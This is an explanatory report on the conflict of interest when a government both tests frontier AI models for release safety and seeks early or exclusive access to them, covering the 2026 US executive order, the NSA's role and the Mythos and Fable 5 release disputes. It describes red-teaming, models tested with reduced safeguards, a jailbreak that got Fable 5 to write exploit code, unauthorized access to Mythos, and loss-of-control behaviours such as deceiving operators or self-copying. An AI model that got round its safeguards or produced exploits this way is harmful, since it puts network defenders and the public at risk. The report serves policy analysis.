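# Conflicts between judging AI release safety and government priority access to frontier models

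## How a government can be both judge and customer of an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones, and people use them to write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Over the past three years, the British and American governments have set up bodies that test these models before release, because a model that helps a chemist or a network engineer may also help someone poison people or steal. Both governments are also customers. In the United States, intelligence, military and cyber defence agencies want the newest models for their own work, in some cases before anyone else has them.

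The testers help judge release safety, meaning whether a developer can give a model to a stated group of users without unacceptable harm. The judgment depends on the group. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software may be safe to give to the hospital's security staff but unsafe to put on a public website.

### What testers do before a release

The British testing body opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several kinds of test. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow first measure of what a model knows. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model for harmful abilities and try to break its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with the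 model than with existing tools such as internet search. In agent tests, evaluators give the model a goal and tools such as a web browser, then see how far it gets alone.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was renamed after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Earlier documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

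FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a newer set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions are dual-use, meaning that an honest answer, such as the steps for synthesising a protein, could serve a good or bad purpose. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the set. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

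By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense because a refusal hides what a model can do, and safeguards can fail. In the British institute's early trials, users broke them immediately with simple prompts, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. As a result, government testers may hold a more dangerous version of the model than any ordinary customer will get.

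### Why the dangerous capability is the one a state wants

Some software flaws let outsiders read data or run commands without the owner's permission. A defender who finds such a flaw reports it so that the maker can write a patch for users to install. An attacker keeps it secret to prevent a patch and writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, so a model that is good at this can help either. Defense One (2026) described the new models as a help to defenders fixing flaws and a new way into networks for hackers.

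The US National Security Agency (NSA) both gathers signals intelligence, much of it from foreign networks, and protects US national security systems. Anthropic held the first version of its model Mythos back from public release because people could misuse its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. The NSA is already using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that the agency uses Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

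A safety test for cyber capability is also a product test. If evaluators report that a model broke into a network that every earlier model had failed to breach, their finding is a reason to keep the model from the public and also for the NSA to acquire it.

The overlap is only partial. UK AISI also looks for abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself online, and no agency wants those in a tool. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's June directive on AI in national security work, requires that the systems agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. For these risks, a government that is both judge and customer faces a different temptation, which is to accept thin evidence about the unwanted behaviour to get the useful abilities that come with it.

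### Four roles

A government acts as a *safety judge* when one of its bodies makes a finding that affects whether, when or to whom a developer releases a model. Many of these bodies have no legal power to block a release, and they don't need it to fit this definition. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the British institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that the institute also cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this lack of statutory power among the gaps in British policy. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In remarks quoted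 in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imagined companies asking it whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

A developer that learns from government testers what its model can do may still delay the model, add safeguards or limit its release. Other parts of the government may also have powers that the testers lack.

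The government is a *user* when its agencies use a model in their work. In NSPM-11, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and to close the gap between what the public has and what those staff have. Civilian agencies are users too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, received full access to Mythos Preview in June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

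The government acts as a *controller* when it decides or influences who else gets a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Control can disrupt the government's own use of a model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

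Finally, governments *promote* their AI industries. In August 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the same day the White House told developers its new testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. CAISI itself has to promote the industry as well as evaluate it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both evaluating national security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad as part of the center's mission.

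It matters whether one agency holds both roles or different parts of a government do. The NSA holds both. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Under Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on government access before release, the agency's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute is more separate from the customer role. It exists to test models and do research, although it draws some of its policy, operations and strategy staff from the national security community. Pressure on its findings would more likely come from colleagues and ministers than from its own mission.

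### Priority access, test access and operational use

Priority access means that a government gets to use a model on better terms than others. It has three forms. The first is early access, where agencies get a model before other users. The second is exclusive access, as when a developer builds a customised version for an intelligence service and supplies it to nobody else. The third is a first claim on computing capacity. Frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips, and when those are scarce, some users have to wait. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed to "codify priority access to computing resources" for the Defense Department in a national emergency, as Defense One (2025) reported. Under such a rule, a hospital or bank could keep its contractual right to a model and still find it slow or unavailable.

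All three concern operational use, in which an agency uses a model for its own cyber defence, intelligence or military work. Test access is narrower because the government receives the model only to measure what it can do and how it behaves. An agency with only test access learns about the model but cannot use it in its operations.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency is evaluating a model or using it. Defense One notes that "access" could mean use through a company's own service, a copy running inside a government environment, or security testing on classified networks. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings and allow evaluators from across government to take part, so some of the people who evaluate a model may work for agencies that hope to use it. The reported NSA work with Mythos is even harder to classify. If an agency tests whether a model can find weaknesses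 in a foreign military network by trying it on the real network, a successful test would also produce intelligence.

### Conflict of interest, capture and corruption

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a duty to judge a matter on certain grounds and also has another interest that could sway the judgment. In this case, the government has a duty to assess whether a model is safe to release, and it also has an interest in obtaining the model or in others not having it. The conflict comes from holding this position, regardless of how anyone behaves. Similarly, a court judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict from the start of the case, even if the ruling turns out to be correct.

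In regulatory capture, an overseer gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, often because the two exchange staff, information and favours. A testing body that softened its reports to help domestic developers sell abroad would be an example, and the government's role as promoter makes that more likely. A government that wants a model for itself can have a conflict of interest even when it is on bad terms with the developer, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic.

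Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, such as clearing a model in return for money or a job. An NSA director who wants a model to protect military networks gains nothing personally and is pursuing a lawful public aim.

Officials' honesty and patriotism are a good defense against a charge of corruption but not against a charge of conflict of interest, since people can be biased without noticing it. Showing that the NSA has a conflict does not show that it has misjudged any model. But the conflict alone makes its verdicts harder to trust, because outsiders cannot tell whether a finding is sound or just convenient for the agency. Even a slight bias can also change which borderline models pass.

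### Two directions of error

The conflict can bias a verdict in two directions. *Excess restriction* means withholding a model from others more than its risks justify. An agency that exploits flaws in foreign software has a motive for this, because each new holder of the model may find and patch the flaws the agency relies on. *Excess leniency* means clearing a model for use, especially the government's own use, despite risks that should have stopped it. An instruction to deliver new models "without delay" creates a motive for leniency, as does a carve-out, a rule that exempts military, intelligence or classified activity from a regulator's oversight, because the agency then doesn't have to satisfy anyone outside it.

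Officials can make both errors about one model at the same time, when they find it too dangerous for banks and good enough for the intelligence services. This difference does not prove bias, because cleared staff working on isolated networks may pose less risk than the general public. A fairer test is whether officials would reach the same finding about an outside user with equally good security. If they would not, their decision rests on something other than risk.

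Government agencies also have different interests, so the direction of any bias depends on which one makes the final decision. CISA has reason to want defensive tools spread widely, including to rural hospitals and local utilities. An agency that promotes the industry wants fast releases for everybody, which would make it lenient in all its reviews.

### Where the conflict can enter

The conflict can first arise in setting the *threshold*, the level of capability at which a model comes under special treatment. The government gets early access to more models if the threshold is low, but a high threshold lets risky models through. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that a classified threshold gives the US government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that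 developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to label their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes.

A government's choice of tests can also bias its evaluation toward its needs as a customer. Evaluators who measure little besides hacking skill will learn a lot about a model's value to a spy agency and less about whether it obeys its operators. Under NSPM-11, the NSA director also helps write the standard test methods for AI in national security work, so a prospective user helps define what counts as passing. Keeping the test questions secret makes any bias hard to detect, but secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely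 distributed tests, so their scores stop measuring real ability.

*Timing* matters most when the government tests a model and uses it operationally during the same period. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer's other chosen recipients get it. A longer review means more work for an agency that is only testing the model, but it gives an agency that is also using the model more time with a tool that others lack. Davis Wright Tremaine also raises the possibility that officials could use the review period to extract concessions from developers.

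The order also lets developers and the government together choose trusted partners, the organisations that receive a covered frontier model before general release. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no established criteria for the choice. A company that is not chosen cannot tell whether officials thought its security was poor or preferred another organisation, and it may have to defend its network against flaws that its competitors have already found.

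The last place a conflict of interest can enter is *publication*. UK AISI withholds sensitive results with good reason, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But withholding results can also shield a convenient verdict from scrutiny. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. NIST's page for the centre still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a testing body published results only for foreign models, readers could not compare them with domestic ones and would have little means of detecting bias in the threshold, the tests, the timing or the list of recipients.

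## The US rules for government access before release

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's testers access to their major new models before and after public release. The Miami Herald notes that the testing body was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

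Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements continue under new terms. A Commerce spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST says the renegotiation aligned them with the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

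Under those directives, CAISI is the industry's main contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. Its agreements are supposed to help developers improve their products voluntarily and help the government learn what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors. Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST announced more than 40 evaluations, some of them run with reduced safeguards, but did not name the models or report how many evaluations had led a developer to change a model.

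The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials do not block releases under these agreements, but that their reviews could affect how and when a model comes out. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of CAISI director after four days that spring, and Chris Fall replaced him.

### The path to the June order

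Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the government's plans. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that by late April, CAISI and the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, the main civilian cyber defense agency, did not.

White House officials considered several designs for a testing system. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that, in one design, the Pentagon would have led safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. Later in May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might handle classified testing. Under either plan, the agency testing the models would also have been a prospective user of them.

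A draft executive order from May would have given the government 90 days of early access, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases.

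It is less clear what else changed. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing in the earlier draft as mandatory. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. If that was the draft Trump turned down, he changed little besides the number of days.

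### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to write the rules on access: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. Commerce, which had run the government's testing agreements since 2024, has only an advisory role under the order.

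Under clause (a), the three officials are to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the War Department. It does not name NIST here.

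"Such a determination" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it most naturally refers to setting the threshold. Defense One gives the usual reading, that the director decides which models meet the threshold. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The NSA gains an important power under all three readings, but only under the usual one does its director judge individual models.

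Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing meets the threshold.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
- They can work with the government to select trusted partners for early access, in order to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

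The second part matters most for the conflict of interest because the clause gives no purpose for the government's access. The order leaves officials to write the requirements on "use", which could limit agencies to testing. An agency could use the model for its own operations during the 30 days unless those requirements rule it out. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators obtain covered models where appropriate, so it treats these models as useful tools as well as hazards.

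Under clause (c) of section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that Commerce applied to two Anthropic models ten days later.

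Section 5 also says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer therefore cannot rely on the order itself to challenge its designation in court.

### What the 30 days come before

Under clause (b), the access period runs before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service correctly describes. Many reports misdescribe this timing. Breaking Defense wrote that the government and selected partners would get access for 30 days "prior to publication", and The Next Web also described a review before public release.

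The government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, then the public. The order sets a time limit only for the first stage. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone else on December 1. The government could have it from September 1, a month before the banks and three months before the public. The order does not specify whether agencies must give up the model when the banks receive it, or how the time limit works for a developer that skips the partner stage.

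So the order gives the government access before the hospitals, banks and utilities that would use the model to defend themselves. Its lead over the public can be much longer than 30 days. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, a description that fits a user of the model better than a safety tester.

The review need not delay a release if the developer is still doing its own final checks. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testers then examine roughly what customers will receive, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

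### Capability without a safety standard

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A high score makes the model a covered frontier model, and the developer can then offer the government access. Section 3 does not specify what should happen next. It does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", sets no standard for judging a model safe, and requires no finding at the end of the review.

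A hacking score leaves out much of what officials need to know to judge a model's safety. If a model can break into a well-defended network, they still have to find out whether its safeguards would stop a customer from using that ability, whether it follows its instructions, and whether a particular hospital could keep the model secure. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful for making a chemical weapon would fall below the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

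The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. It also warns that the voluntary scheme will miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

The order sets no standard for asking a developer to hold a model back, so officials have to decide on some other basis, and outsiders have no published test to compare their decision with.

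A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Budd cited the article in a letter asking officials to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued mainly that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. Publication would also give outsiders a second set of results to compare with the NSA's classified ones.

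### The unpublished August framework

The three officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On August 4, White House staff went over it with invited companies. The staff did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies without an invitation did not learn what it contained. Forlini (2026) also reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

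People briefed on the meetings outlined the framework to Axios. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Open-weight models are not covered. During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

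If this account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. First, "national security risks" could include chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking, so officials may have more discretion than the cyber benchmark alone would give them. Second, the framework exempts open-weight models, while the order's text does not. Nextgov notes that this exemption leaves open how the administration will assess the security of the technology it wants the rest of the world to adopt. A developer could also avoid review by publishing a model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

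The access logs could help with the conflict of interest because they might show whether an agency tested a model or used it for its own work. But they would only help if someone outside the agency could read them, and the reported outline does not mention anyone who could.

The NSA's Tim Kosiba wants access to "all the models," which is more than the order's testing program covers, since clause (b) includes only models above the cyber threshold. The NSA can buy released models like any other customer. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and Defense One cautions that his remarks do not show that the program was fully operating.

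The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for UK AISI's voluntary access to American models.

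### Choosing trusted partners

Before the order, Anthropic decided for itself who would receive Mythos early. It shared a preview with about 150 organizations important to cyber defense so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The order gives the government a role in this decision, but it does not specify which office will decide or give criteria beyond the general aims of secure innovation and protecting infrastructure.

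In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it had shared their participation with the government, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This could mean that officials approved each partner or that they only received a list, so a company left off the list would not know whether to complain to OpenAI or to the government.

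The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that a place on the whitelist may be among the "hottest tickets" in corporate America. Axios found in August that it was unclear who would qualify, including whether foreign governments could.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that secret selection invites abuse. Its hypothetical example is an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the same secrecy could hide a milder bias toward companies that already work with the intelligence agencies.

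### The September order and accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
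2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord covers more risks than section 3 of the June order and addresses alignment directly. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

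None of the accord's four layers requires a government body, so it offers a judge that does not want the model for intelligence work. But it gives that judge no power over the government's own use of a model. It also relies on companies with a commercial interest in release to set up the controls and act on the auditors' findings. The accord does not change the NSA's role under the June order.

The executive order on terminology, which Trump signed the same day, does not change who tests models or who gets access to them. A 10-person board to police AI safety may bring a bigger change. Trump said he was considering such a board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who might sit on it. He also said he would soon name a new official to lead White House AI policy.

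### Who holds which role

The table lists each body's roles under these arrangements. A dash means that neither the rules nor the reporting described above gives the body that role. Trusted-partner selection is hard to place in the table because the order assigns it to developers and "the Federal Government" without naming an agency.

| Body | Safety judge | User | Controller | Promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
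| NSA | Helps build the benchmark; its director sets the threshold and, on the usual reading, designates models | Uses Mythos experimentally and wants access to all models | Helped write the access framework | — |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | — | — | Opposes burdensome foreign regulation of US technology |
| Commerce Department outside CAISSI | Advises on the benchmark and framework through NIST | — | Applies export controls | Supports US industry as part of its general mission |
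| CISA | Helps build the benchmark and advises the NSA's director | Has had full access to Mythos Preview since June | Helped write the framework; helps infrastructure operators obtain models | — |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark | — | Helped write the framework | — |
| Defense Department outside the NSA | Advises on the threshold where appropriate | Has orders to give its staff frontier models without delay | — | — |
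| White House offices | Advise on the threshold | — | Advised on the framework and present it to chosen companies | Promote American open-source AI abroad |
| Developers | Run their own controls and audits under the accord | Use their own models | Decide on release, subject to government requests and export controls | Sell the models |

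## Four release decisions of 2026

Between April and October 2026, US officials intervened four times in who could have a new frontier model and when, citing security each time. Government agencies were also using such models or trying to get them, so the government had a conflict of interest in all four cases. There is more evidence in some cases than in others that this conflict affected the decision, and much of it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

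### April: wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its early-access program for cyber defenders. About 50 organizations had access by late April, and Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 more. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. That account relies on an administration official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

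The White House objected partly because of the risk of misuse, which was a reasonable concern. Each new customer would give intruders another possible way in, and a small group of unauthorized users in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

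The other objection was about computing capacity: officials worried that serving 120 organizations would make Mythos work less well for the government. This concern is separate from release safety, since it would apply even if all 70 new companies had perfect security. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed it in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties. Neither side gave figures. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, and The Next Web reported that it was considering a new funding round partly to pay for infrastructure to run Mythos at scale.

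The government did have its own use of Mythos Preview to protect. Two anonymous sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was unclear how the agency was using it, but most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. According to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, people familiar with the arrangement said the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

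Demand was also growing elsewhere in the government. Agencies had asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. An anonymous administration official said that every agency except the War Department wanted Anthropic's tools. The Energy and Treasury Departments, for example, could use Mythos to find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system. As the White House considered a formal testing system, some officials wanted first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That arrangement would suit an agency that wants to use a model, or prepare defenses against it, better than one that must judge whether the model is safe to release.

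Anthropic's usage records could help separate the two reasons for opposing the expansion by showing how much spare capacity the company had and whether government requests were already slow. If officials would have accepted the plan had Anthropic reserved capacity for agencies, security was not the main obstacle. Someone judging safety would be expected to assess the 70 companies separately and reject those with weak security, but the reports describe an objection to the whole expansion.

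The White House's opposition did not last. By June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had extended the program to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). This was a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic may have satisfied officials about security or found more capacity. Either way, the expansion counts against The Next Web's suggestion that the government was trying to monopolize Mythos, but by the official's account, the government's own use was still one reason for the opposition.

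### June: the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic described the Mythos 5 deployment as a collaboration with the US government.

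Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

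Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

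Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Accounts differ on how serious this was. The law firm Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, described a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

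Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim by running the same prompts on other models. If the claim is right, Commerce restricted one company's models for something its competitors' models could also do. That would weaken the safety case for the restriction without disproving it. Only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably worry that a small bypass would lead to a larger one.

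Officials may also have used export controls partly because they had lost patience with Anthropic, a reason that has little to do with safety or supply. The administration complained that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials also had no agreed test to apply, since Commerce acted before the classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 could have been running, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out.

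The shutdown hurt defenders. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

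### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Parts of the NSA also lost access, two anonymous people told Defense One. One said that some of the agency's analysts had received notice that they would lose Mythos. The best available explanation came from an unnamed US official, whom The Economist's defense editor cited on X. The official said that the NSA's red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks to find weak points, were authorized to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. When the order forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the red teams lost access along with the project's other members. One of Defense One's sources said that the agency might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements.

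The NSA seems to have lost access to Mythos 5 by accident. Lutnick's order restricted foreign nationals and did not tell Anthropic to cut off American intelligence staff, but the agency was relying on a commercial program that Anthropic shut down to comply.

The NSA's loss of access counts against the view that officials issued the order to secure the government's own supply, since they would then have had good reason to exempt federal agencies or arrange separate access for them first. But the loss is weaker evidence about the government's interests in general. Commerce wrote the order, so the loss may only show that Commerce and the NSA did not coordinate. The NSA also lost less than the headlines suggested if it kept earlier versions of Mythos.

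### The partial restoration

On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to his letter. The exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

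Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, that undercuts the safety case for the order, but this account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it.

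Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. This is not suspicious in itself, because a jailbreak matters much less when the government has approved every user and those users are supposed to have the dangerous abilities anyway. The choice of users is harder to assess. Semafor reported that US officials worried that a Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. That could justify excluding one or several partners, but it would not explain why every foreign organization had to wait. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when it announced the end of the controls.

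The dispute also ended with promises of better access for the government. Anthropic said it would give designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside government evaluators, dedicated teams for "shared government priorities" and significant computing capacity for government testing and research. Most of this is access for testing, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Nothing in the reporting shows that Commerce imposed the controls to get these commitments, although in his June 26 letter Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases.

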